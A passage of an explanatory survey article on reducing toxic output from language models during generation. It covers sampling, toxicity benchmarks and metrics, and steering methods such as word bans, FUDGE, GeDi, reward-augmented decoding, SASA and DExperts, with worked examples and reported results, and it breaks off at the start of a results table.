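# Steering language models away from toxic text during generation: changing token scores and hidden states

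## How a model generates text, and how toxicity is measured

A language model is a program that continues a text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns from very large collections of writing, much of it from the web, and it sometimes continues an ordinary sentence with an insult or a slur. Researchers call such output toxic. Developers can reduce it by retraining the model, or they can leave the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged and intervene while it generates text. They do this by changing either the scores it gives to possible next words or the internal numbers it uses to compute those scores. This second approach is called in-decoding steering, where "decoding" means turning a model's predictions into text. Early work mostly used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. More recent tests use larger models that anyone can download, such as Meta's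 Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

### One step of generation

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given the prompt "The driver behind me was", the model looks up a learned vector, or list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer and token position is called a hidden state, or activation. The Llama-type model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states holds 4,096 numbers.

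Each layer has two parts. The attention part collects information from earlier positions in the text, and the feed-forward part then works on each position separately. Both add their results to the hidden state rather than replacing it. The running hidden state at a position is called the residual stream because every layer reads from it and adds to it. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) writes the final state as the sum of the starting vector, all the attention outputs and all the feed-forward outputs. If an engineer steers a 32-layer model by adding a vector at layer 15, that vector remains in the sum to the end, and layers 16 to 32 compute their contributions from the altered state.

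After the last layer the model turns one hidden state into scores. It uses the state at the last position, because attention only looks backwards and no other position has had access to the whole prompt. The model multiplies this state, h, by a learned vector uᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary. The product zᵢ = h · uᵢ is that token's logit, its raw score. (Most models rescale h just before this step.) A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

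P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2 for "stupid", 1 for "patient" and 0 for "late". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the computation again. If it draws "stupid", that word becomes part of the input to every later step, so one unlucky draw can affect the rest of the passage.

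### Truncation: top-k and nucleus sampling

A real vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens, and at any point in a text most of them would make no sense. Each of these has a tiny probability, but together they come up often enough to spoil a text. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed this with GPT-2 Large in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. Sampling from the full distribution gave incoherent passages, while searching for the most probable text gave repetitive loops. They attributed the incoherence to the "unreliable tail" of the distribution, and the usual remedy is to cut off this tail before sampling.

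Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods set the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and divide the remaining probabilities by their total so that they sum to one. Take five tokens with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01. Top-k with k = 2 keeps the first two and rescales them to 0.625 and 0.375. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 keeps the first three, because the first two add up to only 0.80. After rescaling, the third token has a probability of about 0.16.

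Holtzman and colleagues preferred the nucleus because its size adapts to the context. A small k makes the text bland when hundreds of words would fit, while a large k admits bad candidates when one or two tokens hold nearly all the probability. Rescaling then makes those bad candidates more likely than before. A sampler can also divide every logit by a number called the temperature. Values below 1 shift probability towards the likely tokens, which somewhat reduces variety. To explain why discarding unlikely tokens works, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues later proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability.

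The effect of steering depends on whether it happens before or after the sampler truncates the distribution. Suppose a method pushes the first two of the five tokens above down to a tenth of their weight. If the sampler applies the nucleus afterwards, the fourth token, which originally fell outside it, is now included with a probability of about 15%. If the sampler truncates first, that token can never appear. *DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) truncates the logits of the base model (the model whose output is steered) before adding any correction, so that steering cannot bring back tokens from the tail. The drawback is that when every remaining token leads towards something toxic, steering can only reorder bad options. For methods that run a classifier on each candidate token, truncation also determines how many tokens they need to score.

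### Where a method can intervene

*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) groups methods that avoid retraining by when they act. Pre-decoding methods change the prompt, for instance by adding an instruction to be polite or by rewriting the request. In-decoding methods act on the logits or hidden states during the loop described above. Post-decoding methods filter or revise finished texts, or choose the best of several.

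The three-token example shows how the two in-decoding targets behave differently. The final hidden state is (1, 2) and the token vectors are (1, 0.5) for "stupid", (−1, 1) for "patient" and (2, −1) for "late", which gives the logits 2, 1 and 0 as before. A logit method might subtract 2 from the logit of "stupid". Its probability drops from 0.67 to 0.21, and the other two probabilities rise but keep the same ratio. A hidden-state method might instead add the vector (−1, 0) to the state, which changes the logits to 1, 2 and −2. "Stupid" falls to 0.27, "patient" rises to 0.72, and the harmless "late" falls from 0.09 to 0.01 because its vector points in a similar direction to that of "stupid". The effect of editing one logit is therefore easy to predict, whereas editing the hidden state changes every logit at once. Editing the hidden state at an earlier layer also changes what the later layers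 compute. This causes side effects, but it may also let the method redirect a sentence before any particular rude word becomes likely.

Retraining requires labelled data and computing time, can overwrite knowledge the model already has, and is impossible for people who cannot access the weights, as Pan and colleagues point out. Steering does not change the weights, so an operator can adjust its strength or switch it off for each request.

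In-decoding methods don't necessarily work better than the alternatives. In *Beyond a Global Norm*, Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026) compared seven methods from all three stages on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured how much closer each method brought the toxicity of the model's answers to that of the answers individual users had preferred. Adding guidance and examples to the prompt reduced the gap by 47%, the three in-decoding methods by 29% to 35%, and choosing among finished candidates by about 30%. Rewriting the prompt, also a pre-decoding method, reduced it least, by 28%. Matching individual users' preferences is a somewhat different goal from lowering toxicity overall, but the study is a rare comparison of all three stages on one recent model.

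### What counts as toxic

In practice, toxicity in this literature means a high score from a classifier, a separate program that rates text. For years the usual classifier was Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive others out of the conversation. The service returns a number between 0 and 1, and most detoxification studies count a text as toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher. The definition includes swearing and bad manners, so it is broader than hate speech, which attacks people for characteristics such as race or religion.

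The Perspective score is a proxy with known biases. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw retrained the classifier without notice, so scores from different years may not be comparable. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day. Several recent studies already use Detoxify, a classifier that researchers can run on their own machines. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), for example, uses it to grade Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. A 0.5 from Detoxify may not mean the same as a 0.5 from Perspective, so readers should compare methods only where the same classifier graded them.

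### RealToxicityPrompts

Most experiments on steering away from toxicity use prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, a dataset built by Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020). They took about 8 million English web pages that Reddit users had linked to, split the text into sentences and scored each one with Perspective. Because toxic sentences are rare online, they sampled 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale from 0 to 1. They then cut each sentence in half, used the first half as the prompt and scored both halves separately. About 22,000 prompts scored 0.5 or more and count as toxic, while the other 77,000 count as non-toxic. Most detoxification results concern the non-toxic prompts, because they represent users who get offensive text without asking for it.

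Gehman and colleagues generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, using nucleus sampling with p = 0.9. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of non-toxic prompts. The much larger GPT-3 did so for 50%, so size alone did not reduce toxicity. For toxic prompts, the rates were 88% for GPT-2 and 87% for GPT-3.

Harmless prompts often lead to toxic text, partly because of the training data. Perspective scored 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training corpus as toxic, and at least 63,000 documents in the corpus had circulated in communities that Reddit later banned or restricted. The wording of the prompt also matters. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that led every unmodified model they tested to generate text with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more. The innocuous prompts among these tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase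 such as "full of". On the web, such phrases often lead into toxic text, and the models learned from that text.

The way the dataset was built contributes too. Half of the full sentences sampled scored 0.5 or more, but only about 22,000 of the prompts did. More than 25,000 of the "non-toxic" prompts are therefore the first halves of human-written sentences that were toxic as a whole. This makes the test demanding, so GPT-2's 48% is not an estimate of how often the model would produce toxic text in ordinary use.

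Newer models show the same pattern before they are trained to follow instructions. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on prompts from another collection, DecodingTrust, and report a toxicity of 20% on non-toxic prompts and 99% on toxic ones. For the instruction-trained version, the figures were 3% and 63%. They describe their measure as an average score, so these percentages can't be compared directly with the 48% for GPT-2. Between the two versions of Llama, instruction training reduced toxicity by a much larger proportion on non-toxic prompts than on toxic ones.

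### The metrics

Most papers summarise toxicity with two numbers. Average maximum toxicity (also "expected maximum toxicity") is the highest toxicity score among each prompt's continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or higher. For example, one prompt's four continuations might score 0.10, 0.05, 0.62 and 0.20, and another's might score 0.08, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.04. The highest scores are 0.62 and 0.30, so average maximum toxicity is 0.46. One of the two prompts has a toxic continuation, so toxicity probability is 0.5. Using the usual 25 continuations per prompt, Liu and colleagues measured an average maximum toxicity of 0.527 and a toxicity probability of 0.520 for GPT-2 Large on 10,000 non-toxic prompts.

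A model's toxicity probability is far higher than the share of its outputs that are toxic. If each continuation of a prompt has a 2.6% chance of being toxic, independently of the others, then 25 attempts produce at least one toxic text 48% of the time. With ten attempts, the figure is 23%, so a study that draws fewer samples will report a lower toxicity probability for the same model. Some papers use a plain average instead. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) reports the mean Detoxify score of 20-token continuations. In the example above, the mean of all eight scores is 0.19, from which a reader could hardly tell that one of the eight continuations was toxic.

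Researchers use three further measures to check how much steering has harmed the text in other ways. Perplexity, a proxy for fluency, measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. It equals the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the tokens. If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125, their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens. Researchers treat lower perplexity as a sign of more fluent text, although repetitive text also scores low.

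Perplexity can refer to two different measurements. Liu and colleagues used a larger model, GPT-2 XL, to score text that GPT-2 Large generated, and found a perplexity of 25.45 before steering. Gehman and colleagues measured how well each model predicted existing web text, and found a perplexity of 18.04 for the small GPT-2. These figures should not be compared directly, because the first describes the generated text and the second describes how well the model can still predict what people write.

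Diversity measures divide the number of distinct n-grams (runs of n words) by the length of the text. The phrase "very good and very good" has five words, three of them distinct, so its Dist-1 is 3/5, or 0.6. It also has three distinct pairs ("very good", "good and", "and very"), so its Dist-2 is 0.6 as well. Liu and colleagues computed these scores across the 25 continuations of each prompt and found 0.58 for single words and 0.85 for both pairs and triples in unsteered GPT-2 Large. A method that makes the model repeat the same few safe phrases will lower these scores.

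The common test of knowledge is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a large set of four-option multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing yields about 25%. If a model answers 130 of 200 questions correctly before steering and 124 afterwards, its score drops from 65% to 62%.

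## Scoring candidate tokens with a toxicity classifier

The simplest way to steer a model's logits is to keep a list of offensive words and lower the logit of each one. Subtracting a penalty b from a token's logit multiplies its weight by exp(−b), so a penalty of 2 leaves the token with about 14% of its former weight relative to the others. An infinite penalty bans the token by making its probability zero. A list takes little compute and needs no extra model, but it applies the same penalty in every sentence. More elaborate methods use a classifier to set the penalty for each candidate token based on the text before it.

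### Banning listed words

Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, tested a ban on 403 words with Meta's 2023 model Llama-2-7B. They used the "challenging" part of RealToxicityPrompts, whose prompts had led every unmodified model in the original study to produce toxic text. At the weakest setting of their own steering method, adding the ban lowered toxicity probability from 94% to 50% but raised perplexity from 5.7 to 14.2. The rise in perplexity may overstate the damage to fluency, since a swear word is often the most predictable continuation of such a prompt.

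Half of the prompts still led to text that Perspective rated as toxic. One reason is that harmless words can combine into an insult. "People like you belong in a zoo", for example, contains no word that belongs on a list of banned words. A plain word list would also miss swear words with asterisks in place of letters, which appear in the toxic continuations that Ko and colleagues printed for their steering method.

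Banning words also blocks their innocent uses. A dog breeder needs the word "bitch", and a novelist may need most of the banned words. Ko and colleagues warn that excluding words can cut a model off from the topics associated with them.

Word lists are also hard to apply because the program bans tokens, and a word may be split into several. Suppose a model splits "moron" into "mor" and "on". Banning either token everywhere would also block harmless words that use it. The program can instead ban "on" only right after "mor", but by then the text already contains half a word and has to continue from it. Many words also have separate tokens for their capitalised form and for the form that follows a space, and a model can often spell a banned word out of smaller tokens.

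### Deriving the rule from Bayes

A better penalty would depend on the sentence. Let c stand for "the finished text is non-toxic". The base model supplies P(x | prefix), the probability of the next token x, but the operator wants that probability on the condition that c turns out to be true. Bayes' rule gives

P(x | prefix, c) = P(x | prefix) × P(c | prefix, x) / P(c | prefix)

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so rescaling the probabilities to sum to one takes care of it. Adding an exponent ω to control the steering strength gives the general rule:

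new P(x) ∝ P(x | prefix) × P(c | prefix, x)^ω

Suppose three candidate tokens have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a classifier estimates their chances of leading to a non-toxic text at 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8. With ω = 1, multiplying each token's two numbers gives 0.05, 0.27 and 0.16. Dividing by their sum, 0.48, gives new probabilities of about 0.10, 0.56 and 0.33. With ω = 2, the new probabilities are about 0.01, 0.65 and 0.34, so the token that was originally the most likely is almost eliminated.

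The rule adds ω × log P(c | prefix, x) to each token's logit. A word ban is the special case where the classifier outputs 0 for listed words and 1 for all others, regardless of the prefix.

With ω = 1 and a perfect classifier, steering would produce the same distribution of texts as generating complete texts without steering and discarding the toxic ones. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, call this second procedure potentially very inefficient. In the example, the sum of 0.48 is the base model's overall chance of producing a non-toxic text, so the procedure would discard about half of the texts. It would discard far more on the challenging prompts.

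Values of ω above 1 don't follow from Bayes' rule. They make up for a weak classifier, but they also magnify small differences between acceptable tokens. At ω = 10, the second token in the example has 83% of the probability and the third falls to 17%, although the classifier rated them at 0.9 and 0.8.

The classifier has to score every candidate token at every step, which can take more compute than generating the text. It also has to predict whether a text will be toxic before most of it has been generated.

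### FUDGE: training the classifier on prefixes

An ordinary toxicity classifier learns from complete comments, so it has little basis for scoring an unfinished one such as "You are such a", where the next word might be "star" or "pig". Yang and Klein's method, FUDGE (Future Discriminators for Generation), trains a classifier on prefixes by cutting each labelled text after every token and giving each prefix the label of the finished text. If 30% of the training texts that begin with "You are such a" are toxic, a well-trained classifier returns about 0.7 for that prefix. This is the estimated probability that the finished text will be non-toxic, which the Bayes formula requires.

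FUDGE runs the classifier once for each candidate token. To reduce computation, Yang and Klein used classifiers much smaller than the base model and scored only the 200 most probable tokens. The method requires only the base model's output scores, but the classifier and base model must split text into tokens the same way.

Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on poetry, topic control and formality in translation, but not on toxicity. The poetry experiment is still informative because it shows whether a classifier trained on prefixes can steer towards something several words away. They gave GPT-2 Medium the first line of each of 154 Shakespeare couplets, and the second line had to rhyme, keep the metre and end a sentence. Unsteered GPT-2 never met all three requirements, a version fine-tuned for the task met them 21% of the time, and FUDGE met them 44% of the time. In one successful line, the rhyme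 word "clear" would have made sense as the eighth syllable, but the line needed ten syllables for the metre. The steered model produced "pretty" first, which made "clear" the tenth syllable.

The accuracy of the forecast depends on the training texts. For the couplets, Yang and Klein trained on 10 million passages that GPT-2 Medium had generated, so the classifier learned how that model tends to continue a text. A toxicity classifier trained on web comments learns how commenters continue, and the language model being steered may finish the same sentence differently. Yang and Klein add that FUDGE cannot guarantee the desired property, because the classifier is approximate and the method considers only the top 200 tokens.

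### GeDi: scoring the whole vocabulary in two passes

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, reduced the cost by using a language model as the classifier. They trained a small model on comments that each began with a label, "toxic" or "non-toxic". Such a class-conditional model can predict the next token in two ways, as if it were continuing a toxic comment or a non-toxic one. Comparing the two predictions shows which kind of comment a token points to. If both labels are equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives

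P(c | text) = P(text | non-toxic) / [P(text | non-toxic) + P(text | toxic)]

Suppose the prefix is equally likely under both labels. If "idiot" has a probability of 0.001 under the non-toxic label and 0.009 under the toxic one, adding it gives the text a 0.1 chance of being non-toxic. If "driver" has a probability of 0.02 under both, adding it leaves that chance at 0.5. Whatever the two kinds of comment have in common cancels out, so a guide trained on film reviews can steer the mood of a novel without filling it with film-review vocabulary.

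One run of a language model produces probabilities for its entire vocabulary, so two runs score every candidate. An ordinary classifier would need a separate run for each of 20,000 or more tokens, and Krause and colleagues estimate that their method reduces computation roughly ten-thousand-fold. The score also works as a forecast because the training labels described whole comments. An opening scores badly if toxic comments begin that way more often than other comments do.

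Scores for long texts need correcting because weak evidence from each token compounds. If each of 20 tokens is 1.2 times more likely under the non-toxic label, the combined ratio is about 38 to 1 and the score is 0.97. GeDi therefore raises the text's probability under each label to the power α/t, where t is the number of tokens so far and α is a scale learned in training. With α = 1, the ratio in this example falls to 1.2 and the score to 0.55. Krause and colleagues found that this normalisation made generation more robust across different lengths. It also reduces the influence of the newest token, which a larger α or ω can offset.

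GeDi then applies the general rule with ω above 1, followed by a filter. The filter ranks tokens by their classifier score and keeps the smallest top group whose new probabilities add up to at least a threshold ρ. It also keeps every token whose classifier score exceeds a second threshold, τ, because such a token is almost certainly fine. In the three-token example with ω = 2, ρ = 0.8 and τ = 0.85, the filter keeps the second and third tokens and reduces the first token's probability from 0.01 to 0. Nucleus sampling works similarly but ranks tokens by probability, so it can keep a likely insult that this filter removes.

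Krause and colleagues used a guide with 345 million parameters to steer GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion. They trained the guide on an even mix of toxic and non-toxic comments from a Jigsaw dataset. For prompts, they used the openings of toxic comments from the same dataset, keeping only openings that another classifier could not confidently label. Human raters scored 100 samples per model from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic). The average fell from 1.45 for unsteered GPT-2 XL to 1.13 with a guide trained purely as a language model, and to 1.17 with a guide trained partly as a classifier. On a four-point scale of linguistic quality, the unsteered model scored 3.23 and the steered versions 3.25 and 3.44. Steering increased generation time from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds per token.

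Human ratings make this better evidence than a Perspective score, but the samples were few and the prompts came from the same kind of text as the guide's training data. GeDi did worse on fluency in a larger test. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, rescored the GeDi outputs for GPT-2 Large that Liu and colleagues had generated from 10,000 non-toxic prompts. GeDi had an average maximum toxicity of 0.242 and a toxicity probability of 5.5%, compared with 0.384 and 25.7% for unsteered GPT-2. Liu and colleagues' own method, DExperts, scored lower still. But GeDi's perplexity was 60, while Liu and colleagues had measured 25 without steering. Krause and colleagues always took the top-scoring token, with a penalty on repetition, which may have hidden a loss of fluency that appears when tokens are sampled at random.

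### Reward-augmented decoding

Deng and Raffel went back to scoring candidates one at a time, but with less computation. Their reward model is GPT-2 Small with its vocabulary output replaced by a single number between 0 and 1, where higher means less toxic. They trained it on about 2 million comments that people had rated for toxicity. Like the base model, it processes text only from left to right, so adding a token doesn't change its earlier computations. The program stores those results and processes only the new token for each candidate. For 20 candidates at each of 20 steps, the reward model processes 400 tokens. Without the stored results, it would process 4,200, not counting the prompt.

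The training objective accounts for unfinished sentences. At every token of a training comment, the reward model predicts the rating of the whole comment, and an error at token t counts t times as much as an error at the first token. In a four-token comment, the weights are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Early errors still count, but they count less because the model has seen little of the comment.

At each step the program takes the k most probable tokens and adds β times the reward ρ to each logit:

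new P(x) ∝ P(x | prefix) × exp(β × ρ(x))

Unlike the Bayes rule, this rule depends only on the difference between two tokens' scores, which matters when scores are low. Under Bayes with ω = 1, a token rated 0.2 gets twice the boost of a token rated 0.1, while tokens rated 0.9 and 0.8 get nearly the same boost. Here, both pairs are equally far apart. With β = 10, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the higher-rated token's weight relative to the other by 2.7. With β = 100, a gap of 0.01 has the same effect, so the reward model's scores almost entirely determine which of the k tokens is chosen, and truncation to those k tokens is the main protection against nonsense.

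On GPT-2 Large, with k = 20 and β = 100, Deng and Raffel measured an average maximum toxicity of 0.148 and a toxicity probability of 0.5%. Perplexity rose only from 11.3 to 13.7. At β = 300, average maximum toxicity fell to 0.099, but perplexity reached 20 and diversity declined. Increasing k to 50 candidate tokens at β = 300 raised perplexity to 33 without changing toxicity.

Steering was less effective on Meta's 2023 LLaMA models. At β = 100, average maximum toxicity fell from 0.338 to 0.221 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.337 to 0.232 for the 65-billion-parameter one. Lowering it to about 0.13 required β = 500, which more than doubled perplexity in both models. LLaMA's tokeniser splits text differently from GPT-2's, and Deng and Raffel suspect that the reward model returned distorted scores because it received token sequences unlike those in its training. They recommend building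 the reward model from a small model from the same family as the base model.

Steering adds proportionally less computation as the base model grows. Deng and Raffel estimate that their method needs 3.4 times the computation of unsteered generation on GPT-2 Large and 1.03 times on LLaMA 65B. For GeDi, they estimate 1.9 and 1.01 times.

### SASA: a boundary in the model's own hidden states

Ko and colleagues did without the auxiliary model. Their method, SASA (self-disciplined autoregressive sampling), assumes that the base model's hidden states already separate toxic from non-toxic text. They ran 2 million rated comments through the base model and kept the final hidden state at the last token of each. They counted a comment as non-toxic only if its toxicity rating was zero, which gave them about 1.4 million non-toxic comments and 600,000 toxic ones.

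The classifier follows from simple statistics. Let μ₁ be the average state of the non-toxic comments, μ₂ the average state of the toxic ones, and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how the states spread around their averages. If both groups are bell-shaped clouds with the same spread, the best dividing surface between them is flat. Its direction and midpoint are

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)/2 and b = (μ₁ + μ₂)/2

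During generation, the program appends each candidate token to the text, computes the resulting hidden state h, and measures its signed distance from the boundary, w · (h − b) / ‖w‖. This distance, called the margin, is positive on the non-toxic side. A softmax turns the margins of all candidates into shares that sum to one, and the program adds β times each candidate's share to its logit.

If the three tokens from the earlier example, with base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, have margins of −2, 1 and 0.5, their shares are 0.03, 0.60 and 0.37. With β = 10, their new probabilities are about 0.005, 0.94 and 0.06. The third token loses most of its probability even though it lies on the non-toxic side, because the method compares candidates with each other. The method still works when every candidate lies on the toxic side, but it can then only favour the least toxic one.

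Ko and colleagues prove that this rule gives the next-token distribution that best balances a high expected share against closeness to the original distribution, with β setting the relative weight of the two. The proof treats each step separately and takes the boundary as given, so it does not show that the finished text will be as non-toxic as possible.

The conference version of the paper, *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2025), gives an example in which SASA lowered the probability of "die" from 0.03 to 0.003 after a hostile prompt that ended in "I wish you". In an example from the earlier version, the candidates after a toxic prompt were "and" (0.58), "which" (0.31), "even" (0.04), "as" (0.04) and "so" (0.03), and SASA raised "even" to 0.99. None of these words is offensive, so the hidden states may carry some information about the text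 each would lead to. The example also shows that strong steering can remove almost all variety, and Ko and colleagues did not report diversity scores.

They tested SASA on three models with the usual 25 continuations per prompt, and ran reward-augmented decoding on two of them for comparison. Each cell below gives average maximum toxicity, toxicity probability and perplexity, with β = 500 for both methods. They computed perplexity with a larger model from the same family, so perplexities are comparable only between entries for the same base model.

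| Base model and prompts | Unsteered | Reward-augmented decoding | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, non-toxic | 0.327 / 19.1% / 6.6 | 0.114 / 1.2% / 10.1 | 0.083 / 0.8% / 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, non-toxic | 0.323 / 19.0% / 5.1 | 0.143 / 2.7% / 6.4 | 0.101 / 2.1% / 7.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, challenging | 0.870 / 97.4% / 5.3 | 0.481 / 49.9% / 7.3 | 0.426 / 44.7% / 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, challenging | 0.727 / 89.2% / not reported | not tested | 0.234 / 17.1% / not reported |

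SASA reached the lowest toxicity in every comparison, but comparing the two methods at equal β is misleading because β multiplies a different quantity in each. At equal fluency, reward-augmented decoding did better on non-toxic prompts. With GPT-2 Large and a perplexity of about 10, its average maximum toxicity was 0.114, compared with 0.191 for SASA. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that SASA does not always offer the better trade-off. On the challenging prompts, at the strongest settings, SASA was slightly better on both toxicity and fluency.

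The result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the most relevant to current models. On the challenging prompts, SASA cut its toxicity probability by 81%, compared with 54% for Llama-2-7B, which had no instruction training. Ko and colleagues suggest that instruction training makes the hidden states more informative about toxicity. Another possible reason is that an instruction-trained model has more polite candidates for any method to choose from. Their experiment does not separate these explanations.

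Ko and colleagues fitted SASA's boundary to complete comments and then applied it to unfinished sentences without adjusting it, so the method depends on how well the base model's hidden state predicts what comes next. Some prompts also leave little room for a non-toxic continuation. When one ended in "don't give a", the steered model added the usual swear word.

Profanity was harder to remove than other kinds of toxicity. On Llama-2-7B with the challenging prompts, the rate for threats fell from 0.308 to 0.024 and for identity attacks from 0.249 to 0.017, while the rate for profanity fell only from 0.929 to 0.380. A word list is better at removing profanity than other kinds of toxicity, which explains why the two methods work well together. Adding the ban on 403 words to SASA at β = 500 lowered toxicity probability from 45% to 8%, but raised perplexity from 7.2 to 19.7.

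SASA increased the running time on Llama-2-7B from 2.9 to 3.1 hours, and reward-augmented decoding increased it to 5.6 hours. Ko and colleagues ran reward-augmented decoding without the stored results that make it efficient, so the gap is a poor guide to how long a careful implementation of either method would take.

### Later work on rewards and lookahead

Classifier guidance has since spread to other goals. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, treats it as a standard category and defines the family as a search for the token that maximises a guidance score. Its examples include program code and descriptions of images. For alignment in general, Pan and colleagues list several decoders that replace the toxicity classifier with a learned reward. GenARM predicts a reward for each possible next token. IVG uses value functions, which estimate from an unfinished text how good the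 finished text will be, and applies them to single tokens and to longer chunks. A value function has the same role as FUDGE's classifier, but it predicts a reward instead of a yes-or-no label.

*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) adjusts the vectors that represent the input and leaves decoding unchanged, so it does not require the model's output probabilities.

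*Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) tries to improve the forecast itself. Its method, LTLA, estimates how the text might continue with the help of a hidden Markov model, a much simpler sequence model for which a program can add up the probabilities of all possible continuations exactly instead of sampling a few. On GPT-2 Large, LTLA lowered average maximum toxicity from 0.385 to 0.152 and toxicity probability from 25.4% to 1.5%. Perplexity rose from 25.6 to 29.8, and diversity hardly changed.

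The same comparison lists GeDi at 0.363 and 21.7%, far worse than the 0.242 and 5.5% that Deng and Raffel reported. GeDi's perplexity is 60.03 in both, so these are almost certainly the same texts, scored by different versions of Perspective. LTLA's lead over GeDi is therefore exaggerated. Reward-augmented decoding is a fairer comparison, because Deng and Raffel's unsteered GPT-2 scored almost the same as LTLA's (0.384 and 25.7%). At β = 100 and k = 20, reward-augmented decoding reached 0.148 and 0.5%, and perplexity rose by 21%, compared with 17% for LTLA. On these short continuations, exact lookahead produced slightly more fluent text than a reward model trained on prefixes, but the text was no less toxic.

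## Adding and subtracting the scores of other models

GeDi compares a language model's predictions under two labels and turns the comparison into a classifier score. DExperts (Liu et al., 2021) adds the logits of a model trained on non-toxic text to those of the base model and subtracts the logits of a model trained on toxic text, without computing a classifier score. Later methods replace the two extra models with stored comments, a second prompt or the base model's own middle layers.

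### The DExperts formula

The helper trained on non-toxic text is the expert, and the one trained on toxic text is the anti-expert. At each step, all three models process the same text and produce a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The program combines them as

z′ = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

where z comes from the base model, z⁺ from the expert and z⁻ from the anti-expert, and α is the steering strength. If the two helpers give a token the same logit, the base model's logit stays as it was.

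Suppose three candidate tokens have base logits of 2, 1.5 and 1, expert logits of 0.5, 1.5 and 1, and anti-expert logits of 2.5, 1 and 1. Subtracting the anti-expert logits from the expert logits gives −2, 0.5 and 0. With α = 2, we add twice these differences to the base logits and get −2, 2.5 and 1. The first token's probability falls from 51% to about 1%, the second's rises from 31% to 81%, and the third's stays at about 18%.

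Because a logit is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant that softmax removes, adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities:

new P(x) ∝ P(x) × (P⁺(x) / P⁻(x))^α

In the example, the expert gives the first token a probability of 0.19 and the anti-expert gives it 0.69, so the ratio is 0.27, and its square is 0.07. For the second token, the ratio is 3.3, and its square is about 11. A token ends up with a high probability only if the base model and the expert both assign it a high probability and the anti-expert doesn't.

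Unlike GeDi's score, which is a probability, this ratio can exceed 1. Suppose one token is twice as likely in non-toxic text as in toxic text, and another is 100 times as likely. Starting from even odds, GeDi's scores are 0.67 and 0.99, so the second token gains little over the first. With α = 1, DExperts multiplies their weights by 2 and by 100. DExperts can therefore strongly promote a harmless token as well as suppress a toxic one.

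The lack of an upper limit also means that a rare, nonsensical token can outweigh a sensible one. For example, a nonsensical token might have a probability of 0.0001 under the base model, 0.001 under the expert and 0.00001 under the anti-expert. The helpers' ratio is then 100, and with α = 2 its square is 10,000, which gives the token a weight of 1. A sensible token with a base probability of 0.5, to which both helpers give the same probability, has a weight of 0.5. The nonsensical token's ratio comes from two tiny probabilities, which the helpers have had little data to estimate. Truncating the base model's candidates before adding the correction keeps such tokens out.

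### The experiment on GPT-2

Liu and colleagues made the expert and anti-expert by fine-tuning copies of GPT-2 on comments from a Jigsaw dataset. They trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. They used GPT-2 Large as the base model, with α = 2 and p = 0.9, and tested the method by generating 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts.

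The comparison included GeDi, PPLM and DAPT (domain-adaptive pretraining). PPLM adjusts hidden states with a classifier's gradients, and it was tested on only 1,000 prompts because it is slow. DAPT retrains GPT-2 on the least toxic 2% of a web corpus. The "anti-expert only" variant uses the base model as the expert, and the "expert only" variant generates text directly from the expert.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Average maximum toxicity | Dist-1 / 2 / 3 | Perplexity |
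|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 0.527 | 0.58 / 0.85 / 0.85 | 25.45 |
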